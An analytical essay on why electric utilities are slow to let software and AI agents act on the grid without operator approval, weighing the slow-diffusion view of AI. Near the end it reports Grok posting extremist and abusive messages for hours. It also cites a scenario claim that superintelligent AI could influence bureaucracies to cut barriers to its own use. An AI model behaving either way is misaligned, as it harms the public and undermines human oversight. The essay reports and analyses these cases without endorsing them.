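The timing also makes fear of spending reviews an unlikely general explanation. The delay began in the 1950s, but Burns still described the prudence test as an emerging area of law in the mid-1980s, when utilities were finishing their move from analog to digital computers.

Ownership is also a problem for the theory that regulation was the main thing holding utilities back. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Rose and Joskow, 1988) found that investor-owned utilities tended to adopt new technologies earlier than publicly owned ones, even though state commissions usually have more control over investor-owned companies. Large utilities also adopted earlier than small ones, which fits the idea that money and technical staff matter.

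Regulation explains how much equipment utilities buy better than it explains who controls that equipment. Microeconomic Insights' *Infrastructure investment and regulation* summarises research showing that the American regulatory process leads to too little investment in local networks and too many outages. But a utility earns the same return on a switch whether an operator or a program closes it. Unless a regulator pays for better performance, the utility has little financial reason to give up the approval step.

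Regulators could change that. Mapes, Springett and Little (2023) argue that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, should treat poor reliability more as a problem with how it sets rates than as one of service quality. Among other remedies, they propose linking utilities' earnings to performance.

Having no competitors weakens the pressure to act faster, but utilities automated frequency control while they were monopolies. Monopoly may even have helped new tools spread. The engineer Anjan Bose told Cohn and colleagues that power companies in those days gave away the software they wrote. A company with rivals might have kept a method like Tinney's secret. The reforms of the 1990s are a poor test of how competition affects local switching, because they opened generation to competition but left the local wires as monopolies.

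### Blackouts, and rules that came late

A mistake on the high-voltage grid can spread far beyond the company that makes it. The blackout of August 2003 began in Ohio and cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *Biography of a Technology* describes the paradox behind such events: connections between companies make each company's network more robust, yet the whole remains fragile.

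Fear of a major cascading blackout cannot explain much of utilities' caution before 1965, because experts at the time played down the likelihood of one, as Cohn and colleagues report. Utilities responded to that year's blackout by automating more. The fear also doesn't explain much of their caution about automating local restoration, since a fault on a feeder rarely spreads to another state. The worst danger in local restoration is that software sends power into a line that a worker believes is dead.

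Legal penalties for breaking reliability standards also came late. NERC's standards were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout. Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which let FERC approve mandatory standards and made violations punishable. The first mandatory standards became enforceable in June 2007. By then utilities had used automatic generation control for half a century and restoration software had been available for about a decade, so the mandatory standards cannot have caused the earlier caution. They do not explain later caution about feeders either, because the 2005 law excludes local distribution.

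### Operators and the software's plan

Operators worry that if a machine does most of the work, they will lose track of the grid and react slowly when the machine fails. Too much information can have a similar effect. *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-Making (IGRID)* (Burnham, Hannigan and Reno, 2015), a presentation from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, mentions a senior operator who was "paralyzed with fear" when too many alarms went off.

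The 2003 blackout is weak evidence against letting machines act, though people often cite it as an example of lost awareness. Alarm software in an Ohio control room had stopped working without the operators noticing. That software only informed them, so the case shows that people can also depend too much on a system with no authority.

Sandia tested the concern directly in *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)* (Burnham, Stamber and colleagues, 2016), working with Oracle and with Green Mountain Power, Vermont's largest electric utility. Six of the utility's operators, tested one at a time, each handled five outages in random order on a simulator with a model of the company's own grid. In three of the outages, the software proposed a switching plan that the operator could accept or reject. In the other two, it was meant to offer no help. A former operator played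 the repair crews and other callers, and the researchers measured how long it took to restore power to every customer.

*To Err is Human* (Burnham, 2016), a presentation on the project, reports that the researchers had expected automation to speed up restoration and experts to be faster than novices. The results supported neither expectation. After the team discarded three flawed trials, the remaining 27 gave no strong indication that the software's plans saved time. In most cases the operators used the plan as a guide and did the switching themselves. The fastest operator was a novice, and the slowest was an expert who made sure to understand every suggestion.

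In one of the discarded trials, the simulator mistakenly offered a plan from a different scenario, whose switches were nowhere near the fault. The plan required the operator's approval, but the operator trusted it, carried it out, and took several minutes to notice the error.

These results are only suggestive. Six people are too few for reliable statistics, and they had only just learned to use the software. The outages with a plan also differed from those without one, so the faults themselves could explain differences in time. The software never acted alone, so the experiment is better evidence about the weaknesses of approval than about the risks of delegation.

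Burnham and colleagues also modelled a case in which the operator does better than the software. A storm damages two feeders, one after the other, and the software handles one fault at a time. It reconnects the first feeder's customers through the second feeder just before that one fails. An experienced operator who expects more damage waits for the storm to pass, then repairs both feeders in parallel. The timings were invented, but the example gives operators a sound reason to keep control in storms even if they let the software act on ordinary days.

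### A rule for deciding when to delegate

Many of these causes fit into a simple rule. An institution should delegate an action when

**V > Δp × C**

where V is the value of acting faster or more cheaply, Δp is the added chance of an error when nobody approves the action, and C is the cost of that error. If the machine alone makes fewer errors than it would with a person approving its plans, Δp is negative and even a small gain justifies delegation.

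In Chattanooga, outages before automation cost EPB's 174,000 customers an estimated $55.8 million a year. At 112 minutes per customer, that is roughly $3 per customer for each minute without power. Suppose that dropping the approval step restores power to 1,000 customers five minutes sooner. V is then about $15,000. If an error could kill a worker and the utility puts its cost at $15 million, delegation is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that error by less than 1 in 1,000.

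The acceptable added risk depends on which customers the feeder serves. Businesses bear nearly all of EPB's estimated outage costs, while a household loses only about seven cents a minute. For 1,000 homes, V falls to roughly $350 and the acceptable added risk to about one in 40,000. The calculation assumes that homes and businesses have equally long outages and that each minute of an outage costs as much as any other, so it shows only how widely the threshold can vary.

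A utility that considers only its own finances will be stricter still. Remote-controlled switches save it the cost of sending a crew, even if an operator approves each plan from the control room. Dropping the approval saves little more, and the utility would take much of the blame for an accident.

The rule also fits the functions utilities automated early. Automatic load shedding has a very high V, and a single wrong correction from automatic generation control usually has a low C.

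### How slowly the evidence builds up

To apply the rule, a utility needs to know how often the machine fails. Suppose it fails with probability p each time it acts, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance equals 5%. For small values of p, the solution is approximately

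**p = 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A utility therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 times.

A software company can run 3,000 automated tests in minutes. The five utilities in the U.S. Department of Energy study recorded 266 operations of their restoration systems in a year, so they would need about 11 years to reach 3,000, even if they pooled their results. One utility alone, with a fifth of those operations, would need 56 years. A single failure would raise the required number to about 4,700 trials, which would take the group nearly 18 years.

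These figures illustrate how quickly evidence can accumulate, not how any utility made its decision. They also help explain why experience came faster for some grid functions than others. Automatic generation control, correcting once every four seconds, makes 3,000 corrections in three hours and 20 minutes, while a load-shedding relay may go years before it acts once.

The formula can make a machine look safer than it is. Changing the software, or the AI model inside it, partly restarts the count, because the old trials tested a different system. Trials on three thousand faults in calm weather are also little evidence of how the machine would perform in an ice storm. Trials may share a hidden flaw, too. If one wrong assumption about storms affected all 56 damaged feeders in Chattanooga, their failures would be closer to one event than to 56. These problems can be worst where trials accumulate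 fastest, since thousands of tests that finish within minutes may be nearly identical.

Utilities can also learn faster than the formula suggests. Engineers can inspect fixed switching rules and test them in simulations. A utility can also compare the software's plans with what happened while operators still make the decisions, as DTE is doing in Michigan. Even a very good score would not be enough to determine Δp, because Δp also depends on how many of the remaining errors an operator would have caught.

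### Which causes could arise elsewhere

Some of these causes come from the way utilities own, finance and build the grid, but others could slow any institution deciding whether to let a machine act.

| Cause | What it helps explain | Where it falls short | Where it could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many owners of one connected grid | Little regional voltage control in North America | Utilities also kept approval on feeders they owned outright | Mainly utilities |
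| Regulated returns and spending reviews | Too little investment in local networks | Reviews became important after much of the analog-to-digital delay | Utilities and other regulated monopolies |
| No competitors | Weak pressure to restore power faster | Monopolies automated frequency control early | Utilities and other monopolies |
| Blackouts that spread | Caution about the high-voltage grid | Experts discounted the danger before 1965, then automated more | Mainly utilities, though errors can spread through other connected systems |
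| Mandatory reliability standards | Possibly some caution about the high-voltage grid since 2007 | They came too late for earlier delays and exclude local feeders | Any regulated industry |
| Equipment that lasts decades | Slow replacement of analog machines and manual switches | NSTAR had the switches and still required operators to act | Utilities and other heavy industry |
| Old tools that worked well | Continued use of analog computers | Engineers dropped the simulators quickly after 1967 | Anywhere |
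| Scarce capital | EPB's original 10 to 12 year plan | Some utilities with federal grants still required approval | Anywhere |
| Irreversible harm to people | Approval before software reconnects a line | Relays act without approval where people are too slow | Anywhere that mistakes can injure or kill |
| Operators' loss of awareness | Staged trials and continued manual switching | An operator can approve a bad plan | Anywhere that people supervise machines |
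| Slow build-up of evidence | Long trials of restoration software | Utilities accepted load-shedding relays that rarely act | Anywhere that the action is rare or conditions keep changing |

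## What do utilities let AI do now?

Utilities mostly let AI advise. In the best-documented North American and European cases, AI systems read alarms, run studies and recommend actions, and a person decides what happens to the grid. The most likely exception is a pilot in a Chinese county, where an AI system appears to have stopped hydropower units and reconfigured power lines by itself in June 2026.

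The closed loops that utilities accepted in earlier decades follow rules or equations that engineers wrote. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data, so engineers can't simply read its rules to find out what it will do. Learned models include large language models and programs trained by reinforcement learning, which try many actions, often in a simulator, and learn to prefer those that score well. France's zone controllers compute their own responses, but they do so from an explicit model of the local grid, so RTE's willingness to let them act is a poor guide to whether a utility would trust a learned model.

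### Advisers in the control room

| System | Where, and at what stage | Level of authority | What it may do without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OATI Genie | California's grid operator; deployed, still in development | Probably informs | Probably reads and summarises outage information |
| eGridGPT | National Laboratory of the Rockies; research | Recommends; acts after approval in one example | Interprets alarms and data |
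| GridMind | Argonne National Laboratory; research | Recommends | Runs simulations |
| GridOptions | TenneT, the Netherlands; deployed in the control room | Recommends | Works out ways to relieve overloaded lines |
| Enline's assistant | No named utility; apparently in pilots | Recommends | Chooses and runs studies |
| Qihang | State Grid Jiaxing, China; in use and expanding | Mostly recommends | Possibly sends work orders and makes calls |
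| Xinchang dispatch agent | State Grid Zhejiang, China; pilot | Possibly acts alone | Possibly stops hydropower units and reconfigures lines |

The California system has the boldest publicity. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), which summarises a conference session sponsored by the vendor OATI, calls it an "industry-defining leap". OATI added generative and agentic AI to the software operators use to review outage information, which had been taking them many hours. The AI agents may do no more than search and summarise. The stated benefits are efficiency and a better view of the grid, with no mention of control over equipment.

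TenneT's GridOptions does work closer to an operator's own. It recommends ways to relieve congestion, which occurs when the lines cannot carry all the power that generators would otherwise send, such as changing the connections inside a substation so that power takes another route. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observing TenneT's control room, counts GridOptions among the first AI tools to reach transmission operators' control rooms. Koster says these tools stay in "assistance mode", with advice flowing only from the tool to the operator.

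RTE's zone controllers relieve congestion without a person's approval. But each one covers only a small area, and cutting a wind farm's output unnecessarily usually costs little. Reconnecting a substation wrongly could overload other lines, so TenneT might want an operator's approval even for a conventional program.

eGridGPT combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that tracks the state of the real grid. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a slide presentation from the laboratory that is developing it, gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of what operators face. That is one every 3.6 seconds. In a sample exchange, the software notices overloaded lines and falling frequency, then offers the operator a yes-or-no choice before each step. It seeks approval to redispatch power plants, but also to re-run a power-flow calculation, which changes nothing on the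 grid. Kroposki's planned next step is to automate fully the way the language model and the simulation work together. That could remove approvals for studies without removing any for switching.

According to Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a case description from the European electricity industry's association, Enline's assistant already watches live data, chooses which studies to run and in what order, and makes a recommendation to an operator, who makes the final decision. Installation takes about 12 months, including a period of shadow operation, in which the assistant runs alongside the operators' normal work, and then a pilot in which it assists them. DTE's programme for restoration software, by comparison, will take five years. A utility that is slow to delegate may therefore still adopt an adviser fairly quickly.

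### The Chinese exception

Solar panels on local lines can produce more power than nearby customers use, and the surplus then flows backwards towards the higher-voltage grid. This happened on 12 June 2026 in Xinchang County, in China's Zhejiang province. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), a dispatch agent built with reinforcement learning instantly issued commands to stop hydropower units and automatically reconfigured two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, which ended the reverse flow.

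If nobody approved those commands, a learned model had the highest level of authority over generation and switching, at least within the pilot. The words "instantly" and "automatically" suggest that nobody did. But Xinhua Silk Road does not mention whether a dispatcher approved the plan or could have vetoed it, and Taiwan Power's "fully automated" restoration system still left part of the job to a dispatcher. A brief search in English and Chinese found no second account of the pilot.

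The task resembles others that utilities have delegated. Its goal is clear, a meter shows whether the reverse flow has stopped, and an operator can restart a hydropower unit if the agent stops it needlessly. Solar output usually changes slowly enough for a person to respond, so the need for speed alone would not explain the decision to let a machine act.

The published results are not much help in judging the agent. Xinhua Silk Road reports that solar forecasts in the area reached 97.2% accuracy and that the share of renewable energy used locally rose by about 32% in a year. But forecasting is a different skill from switching, and a year-on-year comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from changes in weather or equipment.

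Elsewhere in Zhejiang, State Grid's Jiaxing subsidiary uses Qihang, which it calls a virtual chief dispatcher, to assist a human dispatcher. China Daily (2025) describes a dispatcher using it to handle a tripped line a few hours after a typhoon made landfall. Qihang detects anomalies, prepares tickets with one click, makes voice calls and sends out work orders automatically. The work orders may be a small delegation of authority, since they direct people and a dispatcher apparently doesn't approve each one. The company says a pilot cut the time spent looking up information by 30%, and it is extending the system to other counties.

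State Grid also uses AI for office work. Its Jiangsu subsidiary uses a language model to draft plans for connecting new business customers, according to TechNode Global's *AI-Powered Power Service Revolution Cuts Power Connection Plan Preparation*. Each draft takes three to five minutes, down from several working days.

China Southern Power Grid, which runs the grid in the south of the country, has publicised a similar tool. Its press release describes an agent that wrote a plan for a local network, including a risk assessment, in ten minutes at a trade show (China Southern Power Grid, 2026). Its subsidiaries are also interested in real-time control. Yin (2026), a paper by staff at its Guangxi subsidiary, proposes a design in which a regional agent sends price signals to local controllers, each a learned model that makes its own decisions. Its Guangdong subsidiary helped fund *Large language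 model based power dispatch agent framework* (2026), a review of research on language models for dispatching power. Neither paper is evidence that such a model runs part of China Southern's grid, but the search included no query about live control at the company, so it could easily have missed a pilot like Xinchang's.

### Are the agents good enough yet?

How well these agents work determines whether keeping them in an advisory role counts as slowness. In GridMind, language models interpret an engineer's request and then call conventional programs to do the calculations, because a language model can produce convincing but false numbers. Its developers, Jin and Kim (2025), report in *GridMind* that it consistently gave correct solutions on standard test grids with every language model they tried. Argonne National Laboratory's feature article, also titled *GridMind*, presents it as a co-pilot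 that helps operators rather than replacing them.

Harder tests produced much worse results. Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, found five AI agents designed for grid work as of June 2026, GridMind among them. They then tested a prototype of their own with the same basic design, on tasks in planning rather than live control. They graded each task by how many operations the agent had to chain together, with each operation using the result of the one before:

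- At level 1, the agent had to find every point on the grid that could supply a new 100-megawatt customer.
- At level 3, it had to connect a 50-megawatt customer and test what would happen if any one nearby line, generator or load failed.
- At level 6, it had to test pairs of failures and propose remedies.

Tsybina and colleagues tried six such tasks on grids with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 connection points, allowing ten attempts at each. On the two smallest grids, an agent using an OpenAI model solved levels 1 and 2 every time. An agent using a DeepSeek model solved level 2 every time but level 1 in only half its attempts, because it left out part of the new customer's demand. It detected the mistake and sent a corrected request, but the surrounding software treated this as a repeat and returned the old, wrong answer.

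Neither version solved anything at level 3 or above, and neither returned results on the two larger grids. At level 3, the OpenAI version spent its effort working out what counted as a failure and exploring the nearby network, but never sent a case to the program that does the calculations.

The prototype is a poor measure of what frontier AI can do. It used GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Tsybina and colleagues trace the failures on large grids to inefficient software around the model, and a newer version already handles the two easiest levels on a grid with 10,000 connection points. More troubling, the models sometimes picked the wrong numbers from correct calculations or drew the wrong conclusion from them. An operator reading the resulting advice would see no obvious sign of the error.

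The two sets of results are compatible. According to Tsybina and colleagues, most tasks in the GridMind tests did not require a chain of operations. The standard test grids also had unlimited transmission capacity, so no line could overload, whereas real operators spend much of their time dealing with lines that can overload.

A utility that refused to let such an agent operate switches in mid-2026 therefore made a sound engineering decision, whatever its culture. It's also early to call utilities slow. Four of the five agents date from 2025, and RTE took about four years to go from a published simulation to its first working zone controllers. Utilities' restraint so far fits the forecast of slow delegation, but a fast-moving industry might have been just as cautious at this stage.

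### What holds deployment back

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an article in the trade publication Utility Dive, reports two obstacles, unreliable output and output that nobody can audit. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct "what an AI system read, what it did and why".

Investigators traced the 1965 blackout to one relay and the setting that had tripped it. To investigate an AI agent, a utility would need a record of the data and instructions the agent received and every tool it used. Without that record, the utility cannot count the agent's errors reliably, so it cannot estimate how much risk it would add by dropping the approval step. It would also struggle to defend itself before a regulator. Ordinary logging can capture what an agent read and did, but the agent's reasons are harder to recover because a language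 model's explanation of its answer may not match how it produced that answer.

New York's regulator has begun asking for some of this information. On 17 September 2026, the state moved to monitor how utilities use AI for jobs such as inspecting facilities and modelling outages (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). Utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses older machine learning or generative AI (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The first filings were due within 60 days, or around mid-November.

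*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes an inquiry, though the headline calls it an audit. The inquiry starts with a complete inventory of AI uses and the policies that govern them. The commission will then compare those policies with common frameworks for governing AI. It has not yet found that any utility misused AI, and it acknowledged that the extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear".

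The commission defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition puts a program that forecasts demand in the same category as one that operates switches. An inventory by type of model would therefore measure AI use better than it measures delegation, unless utilities also state which systems act without approval.

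Security rules are a more direct barrier to frontier AI. According to Kroposki's slides, NERC's rules for protecting critical infrastructure currently allow no cloud services, so the laboratory wants eGridGPT to run on a utility's own computers, or even on a laptop. The most capable commercial models usually run on their developers' servers or in a cloud, so a control room under this restriction might have to use a weaker model even if its operators would trust a stronger one. NERC's rules mainly cover the high-voltage grid, but local utilities may have similar concerns. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes a separate system from Argonne's for studying new grid connections, also treats keeping sensitive grid models inside the utility as a condition of deployment.

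Poor records are an older problem. In 2020 Avangrid, a utility serving New York, Maine and Connecticut, had its operational data spread across three outage systems, according to Latitude Media's *The state of utility AI adoption*. Most of the data was in spreadsheets and small databases. As with DTE's faulty network maps, a better AI model cannot compensate for missing or incorrect data, though it might help staff fix the records.

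Suppliers put more of the blame on regulators. E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators* reports their complaint that regulators have rejected spending on such tools for years, and that rising power prices have made approval harder. One critic it quotes founded an organisation that connects technology suppliers with utilities, so she has an interest in more spending. Regulators may also be right to reject a tool if its supplier cannot demonstrate its benefits.

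Utilities also have reason to wait for each other. Roberts (2026) writes in *Why can't utilities innovate?* that every utility wants to be third in line to try a new technology. The first one pays for the trial and takes the blame if it fails, while the others can learn from the result at little cost. Waiting may therefore be sensible for each utility even when all of them would gain from a trial. One of Roberts's guests, from the Californian utility PG&E, proposes paying a company to go first.

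Stronger AI should make outputs more consistent and agents more capable, but it would not by itself change a rule against cloud services, give a utility a reason to go first, or remove the consequences of a mistake. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide for utilities choosing AI projects, sorts possible uses by how serious the consequences could be as well as by whether the technology is ready.

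### Influence without permission

AI can affect the grid without a utility formally giving it any authority. Operators may get used to following its advice, programmers may use it to write control software, or customers may let it manage equipment that draws power from the grid.

It is hard to tell from Enline's figures whether operators are checking the assistant's advice or merely following it. Eurelectric reports that they accept 70% to 85% of its recommendations and that their decision time has fallen by 40% to 65%. Suppose that 80 out of 100 recommendations are sound. An operator who rejects only the 20 bad ones has the same acceptance rate as one who rejects 20 at random without reading any, but the second operator accepts 16 bad ones on average. To tell the two apart, a utility would have to check the quality of the recommendations its operators accepted, or plant some bad ones in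 a training exercise.

The assistant also increases the number of studies per shift by five to eight times. Operators can hardly read that many as closely as before, so they must rely more on its summaries. They may be deciding faster because they have better information or because they check less, and Eurelectric's figures don't distinguish between the two.

In Sandia's simulator, one of the Vermont operators trusted conventional software that had offered a plan for a different fault. Operators may plausibly come to follow language models in the same way, but nobody has documented this for the systems described here.

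*Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, plans to use a Google AI model for weather forecasts. Its chief financial officer said a one-degree error can change demand by about 100 megawatts, and that buying emergency power to cover a shortage can cost up to $100,000 an hour. The model only informs people, but its forecasts would affect how much power they arrange in advance. Santee Cooper also plans to have AI agents carry out some processes autonomously. It declined to say which ones, but says people will remain accountable.

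There is much less evidence about AI-written code in grid control. A manager at the chipmaker Nvidia told Utility Dive that AI can write software to help utilities use data they have stored but never analysed. That is a supplier's account of what its technology can do, not evidence that such code controls any part of the grid.

Still, a vendor's programmers could use AI to write an update for restoration software that a utility already lets act alone. The new code would then have the old program's authority without any new decision to trust AI. Engineers could inspect and test it like other software, which would make it easier to check than a language model making decisions in real time. New York's inventory might not include it, because a conventional program written with AI's help is not necessarily an AI system under the commission's definition.

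AI-managed loads are already real. Emerald AI, a software company, adjusts how much power data centres use when the grid is under strain. The company told Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, that it does not directly control the operations of either side and that "utilities retain full dispatch authority". The process has four steps:

1. The utility and the data centre agree in advance on how large, how long and how frequent the reductions may be, and how much notice the utility must give.
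2. The utility sends a request through Emerald AI's software.
3. The software turns the request into targets that the data centre can meet, for example by rescheduling computing work or using batteries, while protecting its most important tasks.
4. The software reports back on what the data centre did.

The utility decides when to ask for help, but the agreement lets software work out much of how the data centre responds. People delegate within limits they have set, much as they do in automatic generation control, except that here the equipment belongs to a customer.

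China has similar arrangements in its virtual power plants, which coordinate many batteries, generators and flexible customers to act like one power plant. Dialogue Earth describes one that told a manufacturer to use less power after a forecast of cold weather. It also reports, citing state media, that AI in some provinces predicts demand, dispatches power and steers customers away from peak hours. It is unclear from these accounts how much of this a person approves.

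Data centres draw enough power for changes in their use to affect the grid. Trabish cites a forecast that US data centres will draw 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. Trabish also cites modelling in which AI data centres could vary their use by 18% to 55% of their average consumption. In the earlier example of two connected areas, generators responded to frequency at a combined rate of 2,500 megawatts per hertz. If a 1,000-megawatt data centre there suddenly cut its use by a quarter, the frequency would rise by 0.1 hertz, ten times the change in that example. A real interconnected grid is usually much larger, so its frequency would change less unless many sites responded to the same signal at once.

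Such a synchronised response is a conjecture, and the agreements Trabish describes could limit it by capping the size of each reduction. But when a data centre's software responds to electricity prices or its own workload instead of a utility's request, the utility's control room operators see only the change in demand. The customer decided to let the software act, so the utility's rules about operator approval never applied to that decision.

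## What does the slow-diffusion view claim, and how much can the grid's record add to it?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations change slowly and people want strong evidence before they trust a machine with anything dangerous. The utilities' record fits that forecast but adds little support for it. Delegation might be slow only where there are gatekeepers, meaning people, bodies or rules that can stop an institution from letting a system act by itself. Utilities have several gatekeepers, so they would probably have been slow even if organisations without them delegate quickly.

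### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish four steps that people often conflate. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads. Diffusion can require changes to firms, norms and laws, so it may take decades even if invention takes months.

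Each step needs its own measurement. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs methods with benchmarks, products with studies of whether they help professionals, early adoption with surveys, and society's later adaptation with economic statistics. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about the steps after invention. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, and legal work includes tasks such as writing filings, where reasonable lawyers can disagree about the right approach.

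Products also improve through use, as developers find faults and fix them. This loop runs quickly when mistakes are harmless. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, whereas developers of self-driving cars needed over two decades. Organisations add a further delay, because their staff have a lot of unwritten knowledge, and a product may have to go through the loop again in each organisation.

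Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about consequential decisions is a list of about 50 applications that predict how individuals will behave or fare, including programs that estimate the risk of crime or child mistreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. They conclude that practice in these areas lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons, and predict that this will continue. The list is good evidence that institutions are slow to adopt complicated models, but weaker evidence that they are slow to delegate authority, since an agency can let a simple formula make the final decision or ignore a complicated model's advice.

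The slow-diffusion view's best example of a safety problem is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. The failure is a reason for caution, but it also shows that hospitals were willing to install a flawed tool. They may have been more willing because the tool only warned doctors and could not treat anyone.

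### The factories that bought electricity

The case for slow diffusion outside dangerous work rests partly on the economic historian Paul David's account of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine, so machines had to stand where the belts could reach. An owner who replaced the engine with a big electric motor kept this layout and gained little. The large gains came once owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of production. To do this, they needed different buildings and had to train workers differently and give them more freedom, which took years of experiment.

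This history concerns the utilities' customers, so it is separate evidence from the record of grid control. It is also better evidence for slowness in general, because factory owners faced competition and rarely needed a regulator's consent to buy a motor. But David was explaining when electricity raised productivity. His account doesn't show how long owners took to let a machine run without someone approving each movement. A factory could have delegated those movements long before it became more productive.

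### Control without approval

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI through audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can reach, and automatic cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a threshold. They do not expect people to approve everything it does, an extreme form of control that they say usually turns into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. Where a job is too fast for people, as in parts of nuclear reactor control, they expect engineers to build narrow automatic tools while people keep overall control.

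That describes well how utilities use relays and automatic generation control, so the grid's record supports this part of the argument better than it supports the forecast of slow diffusion. Anyone who takes "people will keep control" to mean "people will keep approving actions" would draw the wrong forecast from both the essay and the grid.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in the essay that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical work before an institution lets it make consequential decisions. DTE's staged tests in Michigan follow that pattern. The Sandia experiment in Vermont is a warning about that approach's limits, because an operator trusted software that had not proved reliable for the fault at hand.

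Narayanan (2026) added a rule of thumb for today's agents in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference. An agent can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or run automatically, but for now it can combine only two of the three. Grid equipment fits the rule fairly well. A protective relay does high-stakes work automatically but has one narrow job. A language model that advises operators is general and works on high-stakes problems, so a person stays in charge. The learned model in Xinchang County would fit the rule even if it really acted alone, because State Grid built it to dispatch power.

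The rule rests on measurements of reliability. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The team's idea of reliability covers four things:

- whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task
- whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings
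- whether it can tell that it has failed
- whether people can undo the damage when it does

Delegation depends heavily on consistency, which most benchmark scores don't show. Suppose two agents each score 70% on the same ten tasks. The first always succeeds at seven and always fails at three, so its owner can delegate the seven and keep the rest. The second has a 70% chance of success on every task. It would complete all ten correctly less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), and its owner could not safely delegate any of them without a way to catch the failures.

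Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. They presented their forecast as the median outcome, without probabilities. In April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and they said the speed of new adoption was worth watching. Rapid delegation of consequential work in an unregulated field would therefore count against their view. Slow delegation at an electric utility would add little support, because almost everyone would expect it.

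### Air traffic control and other old institutions

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument that a long causal chain connects a new capability to its effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They also warned against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can now offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but nearly a year after ChatGPT added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

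Their example of an institution that cannot easily change is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. They use it to distinguish people's learning, which is slow but fairly predictable, from reforms that need many parties to cooperate and may not happen for decades.

This example has the same weakness as the grid when used as evidence about AI in general. A mistake can kill hundreds of people, airlines cannot choose a rival controller for the same airspace, and equipment has to work with aircraft that other organisations own. It is also mainly a case of old equipment, which does not always go with slow delegation, as the utilities' analog computers show.

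### The case for faster adoption

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, and his colleagues behind the scenario *AI 2027* answered the original essay with the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone, even though hospitals buy a sepsis tool through committees, contracts and training sessions.

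They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. The medical survey that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer found that only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion. Differences in wording and respondents could explain much of that gap, so neither figure is reliable on its own. Both figures also measure use or reliance rather than delegation.

Another of their examples comes closer to delegation. In July 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then posted extremist and abusive messages for hours. X had let a general-purpose model publish to millions of people without anyone approving each post. After this serious public failure, X took Grok down but soon let it resume posting in the same way.

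Whether the fastest adopter matters depends on what is being forecast. If one hospital lets software prescribe drugs, patients elsewhere still see a doctor, so the average hospital remains the better guide to medicine. But if one AI company hands its research to AI, that could change what every other institution can buy. The AI Futures Project is most interested in three adopters: the AI companies, government and the military. The AI companies are skilled, lightly regulated and eager to use their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor set the military aside, so the two sides are partly forecasting different things.

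*AI 2027* also expects AI to help remove the barriers to its own use. Its boldest claim is that companies with superintelligent AI could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. More modestly, AI could remove some barriers without being superintelligent. theahura suggests paying people to let a company record them at work and then training a model on the recordings, which would capture some of the knowledge nobody has written down. AI might also find errors in a utility's network maps or prepare the evidence a regulator asks for.

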